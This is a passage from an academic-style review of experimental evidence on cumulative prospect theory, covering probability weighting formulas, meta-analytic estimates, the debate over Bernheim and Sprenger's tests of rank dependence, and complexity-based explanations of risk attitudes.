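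Tversky and Kahneman chose a power function for utility because the answers roughly scaled with the stakes. The median certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of winning was 42% of the prize for $50, 36% for $100 and 38% for $200. If this percentage never changed, utility would have to be a power function. They estimated each student's parameters by nonlinear regression, and fitting the median answers gave essentially the same values as the medians of these estimates. They recommend their weighting formula for probabilities between 5% and 95%. It fits less well outside that range. The median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10 and a 1% chance of $400 at $12, while the formulas give about $7 and $15.

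Eight more problems measured loss aversion. To accept an even chance of losing $25, $50, $100 or $150, the median student wanted a possible gain of $61, $101, $202 or $280, about twice the loss. When the possible loss in another even bet rose from $20 to $50, the possible gain had to rise by $62 to make up for it. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to these payoffs, which made them all gains. When the smaller gain fell from $50 to $20, the larger one had to rise by only $29. The utility function therefore has a sharp bend at zero and is nearly straight on either side of it, at least for amounts of this size. Rank-dependent utility, which has no reference point, can't explain why adding $70 roughly halves the required increase.

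### Formulas for the weighting function

Tversky and Kahneman's formula has one parameter, γ, for each weighting function. At γ = 1 it is the straight line w(p) = p. Smaller values bend it into an inverse S, which is steep near 0 and 1 and flat in between. They also lower most of the curve, including the weight of a 50% chance. The formula therefore cannot describe a person whose curve bends strongly but who gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.5. At very low values of γ, a larger probability can get a smaller weight. With γ = 0.2, a 10% chance has a weight of 0.058 and a 50% chance only 0.054.

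Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed another form with one parameter:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

At α = 1 this is again the straight line. As α falls towards zero, the curve approaches a flat line with jumps at 0 and 1. Every curve in the family crosses the diagonal at the same point, p = 1/e ≈ 0.37, because −ln p is 1 there and any power of 1 is 1. The slope at that point is α. Prelec's more general form separates bend from height:

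w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

A β above 1 lowers the whole curve and a β below 1 raises it, while α still controls how strongly it bends.

The linear-in-log-odds form also has two parameters:

w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The linear-in-log-odds function gets its name because the logarithm of the weight's odds is γ times the logarithm of the event's odds, plus ln δ. The weight of a 50% chance is δ/(1 + δ) whatever γ is, so δ sets the height of the curve. A δ above 1 means optimism for gains and pessimism for losses. The parameter γ measures sensitivity to probability, and a value below 1 pulls all weights towards the weight of a 50% chance. According to *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie* (Stott, 2006), the psychologists William Goldstein and Hillel Einhorn first wrote this function down in 1987 for a different purpose.

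Here are the two one-parameter forms with typical values:

| Probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, γ = 0.61 | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.421 | 0.712 | 0.912 |
| Prelec, α = 0.65 | 0.067 | 0.179 | 0.455 | 0.793 | 0.951 |

The two curves agree closely at 10%, but Prelec's is higher for likely events, and they differ greatly for very unlikely ones. Prelec's form gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of 0.0040, about eighteen times the weight in the other formula. It also gives two chances in a million only about 20% more weight than one. The choice between the forms matters most at such small probabilities, but experiments seldom include them.

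### Prelec's axiom and the fixed point

Prelec derived his formula from a condition on preferences called compound invariance. Suppose someone is indifferent between $10,000 for sure and a 1/2 chance of $30,000, and also between a 1/2 chance of $10,000 and a 1/6 chance of $30,000. This is a common-ratio effect, since expected utility would require 1/4 in place of 1/6. Let x be the sure amount that this person finds as good as a 1/4 chance of $30,000. Compound invariance requires a 1/4 chance of x to be as good as a 1/36 chance of $30,000. Each probability in the new indifferences is the square of the corresponding old one, as if the person had to win twice in a row. The condition must also hold for cubes and higher powers.

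To derive the formula from the axiom, let t = −ln p and g(t) = −ln w(p), so that a sure thing has t = 0 and g = 0. If x with probability p is as good as y with probability q, then w(p)u(x) = w(q)u(y), and the value of g at q exceeds its value at p by ln u(y) − ln u(x). Two indifferences with the same x and y therefore give two equal differences in g. Raising a probability to the power N multiplies t by N, so the axiom requires equal differences in g to stay equal when every t is multiplied by N. Since g(0) = 0, only the power functions g(t) = βt^α satisfy this requirement, and converting back gives Prelec's two-parameter form. The person in the example has an α of about 0.73.

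The one-parameter form needs a further axiom, which makes w concave wherever it lies above the diagonal and convex wherever it lies below. The curve must then switch from concave to convex exactly where it crosses the diagonal. In the two-parameter family this happens only if β = 1, and the crossing is then at 1/e. Prelec offers less support for this axiom than for compound invariance. He describes preferences that violate it, involving the exchange of sweepstakes tickets for a better chance at a consolation prize, and calls them only "faintly implausible".

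The data put the crossing point near 1/e on average. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates imply 0.34 for gains and 0.38 for losses, and Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho's fits to nine older datasets have a mean of 0.35. But all these numbers assume some formula for w. Wu and Gonzalez (1996), in *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function*, found a way to locate the change of bend without one. The idea is to add the same chance of a middle payoff to both lotteries in a problem. Most people prefer a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. If both lotteries gain an extra 32% chance of $20,000, most people switch to the one that contains the $30,000. In cumulative prospect theory, the difference in value between the safer and the riskier lottery is

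u(20,000) × [w(0.02 + c) − w(0.01 + c)] − w(0.01) × [u(30,000) − u(20,000)],

where c is the added chance. Only the bracket with c in it changes, and it measures the steepness of w at that point. The safer lottery should be least popular where the curve is flattest, whatever the utility function. In five series of such problems, the low points were at 0.37, 0.40, 0.32, 0.15 and 0.35. Four of the five are close to Prelec's value.

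### Estimates for one person at a time

An average curve need not resemble any individual's, so Richard Gonzalez and George Wu, in *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function* (1999), estimated the utility and weighting functions separately for each of ten people. They used certainty equivalents for lotteries over gains and assumed no formula for either function, treating the utility of each payoff and the weight of each probability as separate unknowns. They then checked which formulas could reproduce the results. Stott reports that they could not reject the linear-in-log-odds form or Prelec's two-parameter form, but rejected both one-parameter forms.

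The weighting function needs two parameters because people differed both in how well they discriminated between intermediate probabilities and in how attractive they found gambling in general. Two people can be equally insensitive to the difference between 40% and 60% although one of them likes gambles much more. The linear-in-log-odds form can give them the same γ and different values of δ, whereas a one-parameter form ties the curve's height to its curvature and so must misdescribe at least one of them. The median estimates were γ = 0.44 and δ = 0.77, which give weights of 0.23, 0.44 and 0.67 to chances of 10%, 50% and 90%.

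Other studies of individuals also found that the inverse S is common but not universal. Mohammed Abdellaoui's 2000 experiment, which likewise assumed no formula, found it in 62.5% of participants. Another 30% had a convex curve, meaning they underweighted small probabilities as well as large ones. Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper (2010) sorted people into types by their certainty equivalents and concluded that about 20% maximised expected value. Wu and Gonzalez (1996) pooled everyone's choices and found that Tversky and Kahneman's single-parameter formula was enough once the other formulas were penalised for their extra parameters. Pooling averages out the differences between people that the additional parameter describes.

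### Why utility and weighting are hard to separate

Risk aversion for a likely gain can come from a utility function that flattens or from a weighting function that lies low. With a power utility function x^a and Prelec's two-parameter form, the certainty equivalent of a lottery that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing is

c = x × exp(−(β/a)(−ln p)^α).

In lotteries with a single gain, the exponent a and the height parameter β appear only as a ratio. A person with a = 0.5 and β = 1 will therefore give the same answers to all such lotteries as one with a = 1 and β = 2, although the first has strongly curved utility and the second has linear utility. With α = 0.65, both value a 50% chance of $100 at about $21. Raising the stakes in these lotteries does not distinguish the two people, because c is proportional to x, but using lotteries with two different gains does. The person with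 curved utility values an even chance of $200 or $100 at about $141, and the person with linear utility values it at about $121. If answers are noisy and few lotteries have two gains, however, the estimates of a and β can both be far from their true values even when their ratio is nearly correct.

The same equation shows how much the fourfold pattern depends on utility. As long as α is below 1, a person is risk seeking for gains whose probability is below some threshold. With α = 0.65 and β = 1, the threshold is 24% when a = 0.88 but only 0.07% when a = 0.5. So if utility is strongly curved, the theory predicts the pattern only at probabilities that no laboratory study includes.

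Stott gave 96 people at the University of Warwick 90 choices each between lotteries with payoffs of up to £40,000, and paid out one choice, scaled down to at most £5. He fitted 256 versions of cumulative prospect theory to each person's choices, combining eight utility functions, eight weighting functions and four choice rules. His median exponent was 0.19, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 0.88 in 1992, and his weighting curves were nearly straight (α = 0.94 for Prelec's one-parameter form, and γ = 0.96 for Tversky and Kahneman's). Earlier studies had reported exponents from 0.21 to 0.89. Stott's stakes were unusually large and his participants chose between lotteries instead of valuing them, which may account for part of the difference from the 1992 estimates.

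The combination that ranked best on average was a power utility function, Prelec's one-parameter weighting function and the logit choice rule. But the best weighting function depended on the utility function it was paired with. Prelec's one-parameter form did best with the utility functions that fitted well, and nearly worst with a linear or quadratic one, where the two-parameter version did best because its extra parameter made up for the wrong utility function. A weighting curve that compensates for a mistake elsewhere in the model no longer measures how people respond to probabilities. Stott's result favoring one parameter also conflicts with Gonzalez and Wu's, perhaps because 90 choices between two options provide too little information to estimate a more detailed curve.

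The choice of formula can affect the shape of the measured curve. van de Kuilen and Wakker (2011), in *Electronic Companion to The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes toward Risk*, measured weights with a method that assumes no formula. The method first finds three payoffs that are equally spaced in utility. If a person finds the middle payoff for sure as good as a lottery between the other two, the probability of the highest payoff must have a weight of one half. For the median participant, this probability was 62%. A weight of 0.125 corresponded to a probability of 28.5%, and a weight of 0.875 to 91%. Participants underweighted both small and large probabilities, so the curve did not have an inverse S shape.

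Van de Kuilen and Wakker fitted five popular formulas to the same answers. Prelec's one-parameter form produced an inverse S because it can produce little else, so a study that used only this form would have reported the standard inverse S. It gave the 28.5% chance a weight of 0.32, more than twice what the participants' answers imply. The other one- and two-parameter forms gave mostly convex curves, some bending slightly in the opposite direction to the inverse S. A plain power function, w(p) = p^1.5, came closest to the median data.

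### Averages over 166 papers

Because the estimates vary so much, a single experiment settles little. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (2025), Imai, Nunnari and colleagues collected 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. About a third of the estimates use Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula, and nearly all the rest use one of Prelec's two formulas or the linear-in-log-odds form. Imai and colleagues treated the parameters of these formulas as comparable, which is only approximately true. Their statistical model analyses utility and weighting together, gives imprecise estimates less influence and pulls imprecise outliers towards the average.

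| | Average (95% interval) | 1992 median | Difference when studies use certainty-equivalent lists instead of choices between two lotteries | Variation that study characteristics explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility curvature for gains (1 minus the exponent) | 0.33 (0.31 to 0.36) | 0.12 | −0.25 | 50% |
| Sensitivity to probability, γ | 0.68 (0.66 to 0.70) | 0.61 for gains, 0.69 for losses | −0.17 | 22% |
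| Height, δ | 0.98 (0.95 to 1.02) | no such parameter | none detectable | 21% |

Insensitivity to probability is the most secure of these findings. About 8% of the published values of γ exceed 1, which would mean an S-shaped curve, but these estimates are so imprecise that the model moves all of them below 1. Imai and colleagues predict with 99% probability that a new study of gains would find γ below 1. They found no sign that selective publication affects the curvature estimates, but the evidence for γ is mixed because the largest estimates tend to be the least precise. The average height is close to 1, which means that people are not generally optimistic or pessimistic about gambles, though individual studies differ widely in both directions.

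The curves for gains and losses look similar. The average curvature of utility is 0.29 for losses, slightly less than for gains, and studies that find strongly curved utility for gains usually find it for losses too (a correlation of 0.76). The height of the weighting curve does not differ between gains and losses. Of the studies that report γ for both, 136 found more sensitivity to probability for losses and 50 found more for gains. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains, differ in the same direction. The difference in sensitivity is small, though, and it is uncertain when Imai and colleagues compare all the studies and control for their other characteristics.

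The elicitation method predicts the estimates better than any other characteristic of a study. Estimated utility is much straighter, and the weighting curve much flatter in the middle, when participants go through a list of sure amounts than when they choose between two lotteries. Methods that narrow in on an indifference point step by step have weaker effects in the same direction. The 1992 experiment used lists, and its nearly straight utility and low γ fit this pattern. Studies that use lists may also differ in other ways, so comparing studies cannot prove that the method is the cause. But Imai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ranoua Bouchouicha and others that presented identical choices in both formats, and its results suggest that the method is the cause. Prospect theory does not allow for such an effect, because it assumes that people have the same preferences however one asks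 about them. Estimates of γ are also about 0.11 lower with hypothetical payoffs than with real ones.

Even with all these characteristics in the model, half of the variation in curvature and almost four fifths of the variation in γ and δ remain unexplained, which limits the use of the averages. With an exponent of 0.67, γ = 0.68 and δ = 0.98, the linear-in-log-odds form values a 50% chance of $100 at $35, close to the 1992 median answer. But it values a 5% chance at only about $4, less than its expected value, whereas the 1992 students valued it at $14. The averages therefore do not reproduce the risk seeking for unlikely gains that the theory is famous for. This is partly because they mix studies with different methods. The parameters also vary together across studies, so a curve made from average parameters is not the average curve.

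### How strong loss aversion is

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*. The mean is 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10, a little below the 1992 estimate of 2.25. Few characteristics of the studies made a substantial difference to the estimates, unlike in the results for the weighting function. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists two earlier meta-analyses that found lower values. One put λ at 1.31 in 17 studies of lotteries with gains and losses, and the other at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, in 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. All of these averages are above 1, but they do not support the common claim that losses weigh exactly twice as much as gains.

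The value of λ also depends on the other curves. If someone needs a possible gain G to accept an even chance of losing L, then with equal exponents for gains and losses

λ = [w+(0.5)/w−(0.5)] × (G/L)^a.

In the 1992 experiment, the median student accepted an even chance of losing $50 only if the possible gain was at least $101. With linear utility and equal weights for the gain and the loss, λ is the ratio of these amounts, 2.02. With the 1992 utility and weighting curves, it is 1.72. If the exponents for gains and losses differ, λ also depends on the unit of money. With the average exponents of 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, a person whose λ is 2 when payoffs are in dollars has a λ of 1.66 when the same payoffs are in cents, although their choices are the same. Two values of λ are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same formulas and, when the exponents differ, the same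 unit of money.

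## Experiments that test rank dependence and the source of probability weighting

Rank dependence distinguishes the cumulative theory from separable weighting, but most estimates of w come from answers that cannot test it. For a lottery with a single gain, both rules give the same value, w(p)u(x). The 1992 experiment also included lotteries with two different gains, for which the two rules give different values. In the *Supplement to “On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory”* (2020), Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger reanalyzed the 1992 answers and found that the assumed shape of utility determines whether the weights look rank dependent. A convincing test therefore cannot rely on assumed formulas for u and w.

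### Trading one payoff against another

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, devised such a test. Suppose a lottery pays $24 with a 30% chance, $18 with a 30% chance and some other amount X with a 40% chance. The experimenter raises the $24 to $29, lowers the $18 by k dollars, and looks for the k that leaves the person indifferent between the new lottery and the old one. Bernheim and Sprenger call this k the equalizing reduction. For small changes,

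k / 5 ≈ (weight of the $24 / weight of the $18) × (slope of u at 24 / slope of u at 18).

X does not appear in the formula, so changing it has no effect on k under expected utility or separable weighting. Under cumulative prospect theory, changing X affects k only when it changes the rank of the $24 or the $18. If X is $23, the $24 is the best payoff and has a weight of w(0.3). If X is $30, the $24 is the middle payoff and has a weight of w(0.7) − w(0.4). The $18 is the worst payoff in both cases, so its weight stays at 1 − w(0.7). The slopes of u also stay the same, so k changes by the same percentage as the weight of the $24. With the 1992 curves, raising X from $23 to $30 lowers this weight from 0.318 to 0.164, so k should fall from $3.22 to $1.67.

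Bernheim and Sprenger recruited 153 people at Stanford and analysed the 143 who never switched back and forth within a list. In each row of a list, participants chose between the original lottery and one with $29 and a lower third payoff, and the row where they switched revealed their k. The experiment used three sets of probabilities and six values of X, three below $24 and three above $29.

| Chances of X, $24 and $18 | Average k, X below $24 | Average k, X above $29 | Change | k that keeps expected value constant |
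|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | $9.02 | $9.28 | +3% | $15.00 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | $4.32 | $4.34 | +1% | $5.00 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | $2.63 | $2.56 | −3% | $2.50 |

The rank of the $24 made no detectable difference to k, and the confidence intervals exclude changes of more than 7%. The same people also gave certainty equivalents for seven lotteries with a single gain, which produced an ordinary inverse S with γ = 0.715. This curve implies that k should fall by 22% to 46%, measured as differences in logarithms (20% to 37% in ordinary percentages), when X moves above the $24. The median participant's k did not change at all, which suggests that the average does not hide people changing in opposite directions. The change that a person's own curve predicted was also uncorrelated with the change that person showed.

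The differences between the rows of the table rule out a straight-line w, which would have reconciled these results with the cumulative theory by making w(0.3) equal to w(0.7) − w(0.4). In the column for X below $24, only the probabilities change and the ranks stay fixed. Participants gave up about the right amount when the $18 had a 60% chance, but only $9 instead of $15 when it had a 10% chance, so they gave the worst payoff far more than 10% of the weight in that case. In the cumulative theory, k in this column is proportional to 1/(1 − w(p + 0.3)), where p is the chance of X, so the three amounts show how the slope of w changes. Bernheim and Sprenger estimate that w is about 19% flatter between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9, but under the theory, a k that does not depend on rank requires the same slope throughout that range.

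Curved utility is a poor alternative explanation. With a linear w, a power utility function with an exponent of 0.25 gives k = $8.90 in the top row, close to the observed value, but only $3.50 and $1.80 in the other rows.

Participants might also have ignored X because both lotteries contained it, which would hide any effect of rank. Psychologists call this cancellation. Bernheim and Sprenger therefore ran a smaller experiment in which X rose by $4 and both other payoffs, $36 and $18, fell by k, so that the two lotteries had no payoff in common. With the 1992 weights, linear utility and chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, k should be about $2.35 when X is the best payoff, $1.10 when it is in the middle and $4.44 when it is the worst. Bernheim and Sprenger again found no sign of rank dependence and concluded that people transform probabilities without regard to rank.

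### Whether the answers were preferences

The strongest defence of the theory, *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger’s Experiment* (Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues, 2020), appeared within weeks and argues that the participants used shortcuts to get through a tedious task. Each person faced 980 rows of choices, most of them between nearly identical lotteries, and was paid for one row. The choice in that row traded roughly a 30% chance of a few extra dollars against a chance of losing a few. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had described this problem long before. Stakes must be small to keep utility nearly linear, but people may not bother about small amounts. Someone who repeats a simple rule for trading $5 against k will give stable answers that don't depend on X.

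Abdellaoui and colleagues also object that Bernheim and Sprenger left out relevant evidence. Weber and Kirsner (1997) used the same kind of lotteries but asked people to price them, which prevents cancellation, and found rank dependence. Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg (2007) measured trade-offs between payoffs using larger amounts, a visual display and filler questions, and found that weights changed with rank. However, this experiment used events without stated probabilities, and some weights changed when the ranks did not, which no version of the cumulative theory allows. Abdellaoui and colleagues also say that Bernheim and Sprenger tested payoffs moving between the middle and the top, where rank dependence is weak, rather than between the middle and the bottom, where it is strong.

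Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, answered most of this with a new online experiment on 697 people. They used only probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and tested seven versions of the procedure. Every participant saw the lotteries as pictures and practised by drawing from the distribution 18 times. In six versions, people stated a value for k, saw what it implied for amounts just above and below, and could revise it. This replaced 585 rows of choices with nine decisions. Some versions multiplied the payoffs by 4 or 16. X could now also be the worst payoff, and in some tasks X was $1 lower in one lottery than in the other, so the two had no identical payoff to cancel.

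| Rank of X | k with the 1992 curves | Observed k, version closest to the 2020 experiment | Observed k, average of all seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | $1.67 | $4.35 | $4.39 |
| Middle | $3.22 | $4.27 | $4.34 |
| Worst | $9.40 | $4.25 | $4.47 |

(The last column rescales k to a $5 increase, and the predictions are for payoffs of $24 and $18.)

These results answer the objection that the experimenters looked for rank dependence in the wrong place. The 1992 curves imply that k should nearly triple when X falls from the middle rank to the lowest, but k did not change. The tasks with the $1 difference gave the same averages. Participants noticed the dollar, since they accepted a larger k when it favoured the new lottery. This makes it less likely that they were cancelling payoffs that were merely similar.

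Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, replies that failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. The data indeed cannot prove that the difference is exactly zero, but Bernheim and Sprenger's experiment had ample power to detect an effect of the size that the theory's usual estimates imply. The average change in k between X at the top and X in the middle was −1% with a standard error of 3 percentage points, while the 1992 curves imply a change of 66 points. Abdellaoui and colleagues had worried that noisy preferences would make ratios of such small amounts useless, but that much noise would have produced wide intervals, and the intervals were narrow.

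Wakker's point about stakes is stronger. People respond to the difference between the lotteries, and most versions multiplied X, Y and Z but kept the increase at $5. Only one version raised the increase, to $20, and paid real money, and it paid one participant in 20 for one of nine decisions. In that version k was about 15% lower when X was in the middle than when it was at the top, with a standard error of 7 points. Wakker takes this as a hint of rank dependence. But an inverse S implies a difference in the opposite direction, and a barely curved function such as w(p) = p^1.1 would produce the observed difference. This is also one of many comparisons, and the version with a hypothetical increase of $80 showed nothing similar. Larger real stakes could still change the result, but they would have to create an effect that has been close to absent so far.

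Wakker also argues that Bernheim and Sprenger could not separate utility from weighting, since their certainty equivalents came from lotteries with a single gain. He is right about those estimates, for the reason given in the previous section, so the predicted drops of 22% to 46% depend on an assumed utility function. The finding that w is curved does not depend on that assumption, because it comes from how k responds to probabilities. Bernheim and Sprenger made this point in a 2023 response, and in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, Wakker (2024) concedes that he had overlooked it. He maintains his other criticisms, including that they need approximately linear utility while claiming not to. That assumption is harmless for k of $2 to $5, and Wakker considers it reasonable.

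Nobody can settle after the fact whether participants used shortcuts, and Wakker concedes that one can only argue about how plausible it is. But if the defence is right that three-payoff lotteries are too complicated for people to express preferences about, the cumulative theory loses much of the range where its predictions differ from its rival's, since the two agree on lotteries with one payoff. When Wakker wrote, Hirshman and Wu were preparing a replication with improved materials.

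Bernheim and Sprenger's alternative to cumulative prospect theory is much weaker than their evidence against it. They return to separable weighting, which can value a lottery above its highest payoff, as the earlier example with ten payoffs showed. Abdellaoui and colleagues construct an example in which it values a lottery at more than six times its highest payoff.

### Splitting one outcome into two

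Bernheim and Sprenger tested for this problem directly. They asked people for certainty equivalents of lotteries that split a given probability equally between two payoffs, one slightly above some amount and one slightly below it, and pay a different amount otherwise. Separable weighting gives the two halves more weight than the whole, so valuations should drop abruptly when the two payoffs become equal. Cumulative prospect theory implies no jump. Valuations in fact jumped upwards, so people valued the lottery with two payoffs more than the nearly identical one with three. Bernheim and Sprenger attribute this to a dislike of complicated lotteries, and see the special appeal of certainty, which involves only one payoff, as an extreme case of that dislike.

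Many other experiments contradict them about the direction of the effect. Wakker's search of the literature found three studies in which splitting an outcome mostly lowers the value of a lottery with gains, nine in which it mostly raises it and five with mixed results. Splitting had a large effect in Birnbaum's tests. In the choice described earlier, most people picked the dominated lottery until the researchers split the lines so that the two lotteries matched.

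Birnbaum explains both results with his transfer of attention exchange model. Suppose that utility equals the amount of money. Each line of a lottery starts with a weight of p^0.7. In a lottery with n lines, 1/(n + 1) of each line's starting weight then moves to every line that pays less, which represents attention shifting to worse outcomes. The weights are then scaled to add up to one. The dominated lottery pays 96 with an 85% chance, 90 with 5% and 12 with 10%, and its value in the model is 63.1. The better lottery pays 96 with a 90% chance, 14 with 5% and 12 with 5%. Its value is only 45.8 because weight moves from the 96 line to two low-paying lines. When both lotteries are written with four lines, the values become 51.4 for the dominated lottery and 53.1 for the better one, so the order reverses, as it does for most people.

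These parameters do not fit every case of splitting. For a lottery that pays $30 with a 60% chance and $20 otherwise, listing the $30 twice with a 30% chance each should raise the value from $23.80 to about $24.70. Bernheim and Sprenger compared these two displays with real payments and found no difference. The three-line lottery lost value only when its two upper payoffs differed.

Birnbaum and McIntosh (1996) used lotteries like those in the 2020 test, moving a payoff that both options share from one rank to another. If w has an inverse-S shape, a payoff should get more weight at either end of the ranking than in the middle. They found that it got less, and Birnbaum and colleagues replicated the result several times. This is evidence against the usual shape of w in the cumulative theory and against separable weighting, under which a payoff's rank should not matter.

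We can learn little about attitudes to risk from the splitting effects, because people choose differently when only the layout of the gambles changes, and it is hard to decide which of the two choices reflects what they want.

### Predicting three payoffs from two

Another way to compare the rules is to test which one predicts better. In 2022, Richard Gonzalez and George Wu estimated each participant's utility and weighting functions from certainty equivalents of lotteries with two payoffs, for which the original and cumulative theories make the same predictions. They used those curves, without refitting them, to predict the same person's certainty equivalents for lotteries with three payoffs, for which the theories make different predictions. The two predictions differ only in how each theory combines the weights.

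The two rules can disagree by a large amount. The lottery worked through earlier is worth $26.80 under the cumulative rule and $34 under the original one. Gonzalez and Wu found that both rules predicted well, but on average the cumulative rule's predictions were slightly too low and the original rule's slightly too high. Which rule fit better also varied a good deal from person to person. The original rule's overprediction is hard to explain without some rank dependence, since otherwise that rule should have had no systematic error.

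Bernheim and Sprenger, by contrast, fitted a blend of the two rules to their data and found that the share of the cumulative rule could be at most 8%. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. Gonzalez and Wu's participants valued one lottery at a time, while Bernheim and Sprenger's compared two that were almost the same. Weber and Kirsner likewise found more support for rank dependence in valuations than in direct choices. If so, people do not apply one fixed rule across tasks, and the rank dependence they show depends partly on how the experimenter asks the question.

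The evidence supports the cumulative rule more strongly when gambles have more payoffs. Fennema and Wakker (1997), in *Original and Cumulative Prospect Theory*, re-analysed experiments by Lola Lopes and found that her data favour the cumulative theory over the original one. *The empirical adequacy of cumulative prospect theory* combines a review with new experiments and concludes that no single theory describes everyone. Where expected utility fails, more of the choices fit rank-dependent utility, which has one weighting function and no reference point, than cumulative prospect theory. This supports rank dependence, but the result comes from fitting whole models, so it also depends on the formulas for the utility function u and the weighting function w.

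### Whether weighting is about risk at all

All of these experiments treat w as part of people's preferences, meaning that people dislike or enjoy some chances more than the probabilities warrant. People may instead want to value a lottery close to its average payoff, but make systematic errors because the calculation is difficult. In that case, w describes a mistake, and helping people with the calculation would benefit them.

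Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, compared how people value lotteries and what he calls their mirrors. For a lottery with a 10% chance of $25, the mirror pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain. Both require the same arithmetic, but the mirror involves no risk, so it has a correct value that doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. Participants overvalued mirrors worth little and undervalued those worth a lot, as if they were weighting probabilities. They also showed apparent loss aversion in mirrors that could not lose money. The distortions were often as strong as for lotteries, and people who showed them for mirrors tended to show them for lotteries too. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing something presented in pieces.

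Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, re-analysed Oprea's data and attribute his results to a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants made a mistake on the comprehension questions. These participants accounted for the similarity between lotteries and mirrors, and they chose dominated options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Among the quarter who answered every question correctly, the median participant valued the mirrors at about their true worth.

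In his reply, Oprea says that the pattern persists in this quarter if one looks at the mean, that the median describes these answers badly because they are skewed towards the errors that prospect theory implies, and that the critics overestimate how confused people were. But the mean can mislead here, because a mirror worth $2.50 on a scale from $0 to $25 leaves far more room for mistakes above the true value than below it. If 80% of people answered correctly and 20% picked an amount at random, the average answer would be $4.50 for that mirror and $20.50 for one worth $22.50. These averages would look like probability weighting even though the errors were random, while the median would be right in both cases. Oprea's argument therefore depends on his tests of the distribution of answers, but the uneven room for error is a problem for those tests too.

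Confusion would also explain why the same people showed distortions in both tasks, since someone who misreads the mirror as a lottery will give similar answers to both. However, discarding everyone who failed a comprehension question also removes people who find such tasks hard, who would be expected to make mistakes because of complexity. The careful quarter valued mirrors correctly but still departed from expected value for lotteries, so for them w is probably not just an arithmetical error. For the rest, the experiment cannot separate difficulty with the sum from a misunderstanding of the instructions.

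Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) studied what they call cognitive uncertainty. After people gave a certainty equivalent for a lottery, Enke and Graeber asked how sure they were that this was what the lottery was worth to them. Less confident people valued unlikely gains more highly and likely gains less highly than confident people did, so their valuations responded less to probability. When Enke and Graeber made lotteries harder to evaluate, for example by drawing the chance of winning at random, confidence fell and valuations responded less to probability. The same pattern appeared when people judged how likely an event was from a piece of evidence, a task that has a correct answer and doesn't depend on risk preferences.

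A short calculation shows how noise could create the familiar curve. Suppose that a person perceives the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), with some random error, and knows roughly which odds to expect in such experiments. The best guess is then a compromise between the perceived value and the expected one:

best guess = γ × (perceived log odds) + (1 − γ) × (expected log odds),

where γ = S/(S + N), S is the variance of the odds the person expects to meet (on the logarithmic scale) and N is the variance of the error. This is the linear-in-log-odds weighting function from the previous section, with ln δ = (1 − γ) × (expected log odds). The average γ of 0.68 in the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues would mean that the variance of the error is a little under half the variance of the odds. If the person expects even odds on average, a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.12 and a 95% chance a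 weight of 0.88. Nothing in the derivation refers to liking or disliking risk. It also makes γ depend on how hard the question is, which fits the variation with elicitation method better than a fixed taste does.

Enke and Graeber's evidence does not prove that probability weighting is a mistake. Someone may feel unsure because they have no settled preference about a 5% chance, in which case they have no true valuation to get wrong. Making a lottery harder to evaluate also changes the lottery, and people might dislike a chance that depends on another chance. Confidence explains part of why people differ, and someone who is entirely sure of their answer can still weight probabilities.

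The noise account also doesn't settle whether probability weighting depends on rank. Misperceiving the probability of each payoff separately leads to separable weighting, which overvalues some lotteries, while misperceiving the chance of getting at least a given amount leads to the cumulative formula. Experiments on confidence and on mirrors mostly use lotteries with a single gain, for which the two formulas are equivalent.

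## Prediction contests between models on laboratory data

Cumulative prospect theory seems to fail direct tests of rank dependence, but a theory can fail a test of one assumption and still predict most choices well. Researchers therefore also compare how well whole models predict choices that were not used to estimate their parameters. This is a harder test than fitting, because a flexible model can fit chance variation that does not recur in new data.

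*From Anomalies to Forecasts* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2015 choice prediction competition, which shows how much a model's error can rise on new problems. The organisers' model, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), had an error of 0.0073 on the 90 problems used to set its parameters and 0.0098 on 60 new ones. The error of the winning entry, BEAST with an added correction, rose from 0.0059 to 0.0089.

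Test choices can also differ in how new they are to a model. Researchers can hold back some of each person's answers and predict them from the rest, which favors models that adapt closely to individuals. They can also predict how new people will answer new problems, which favors models that describe people in general.

### 58 models on 19 datasets

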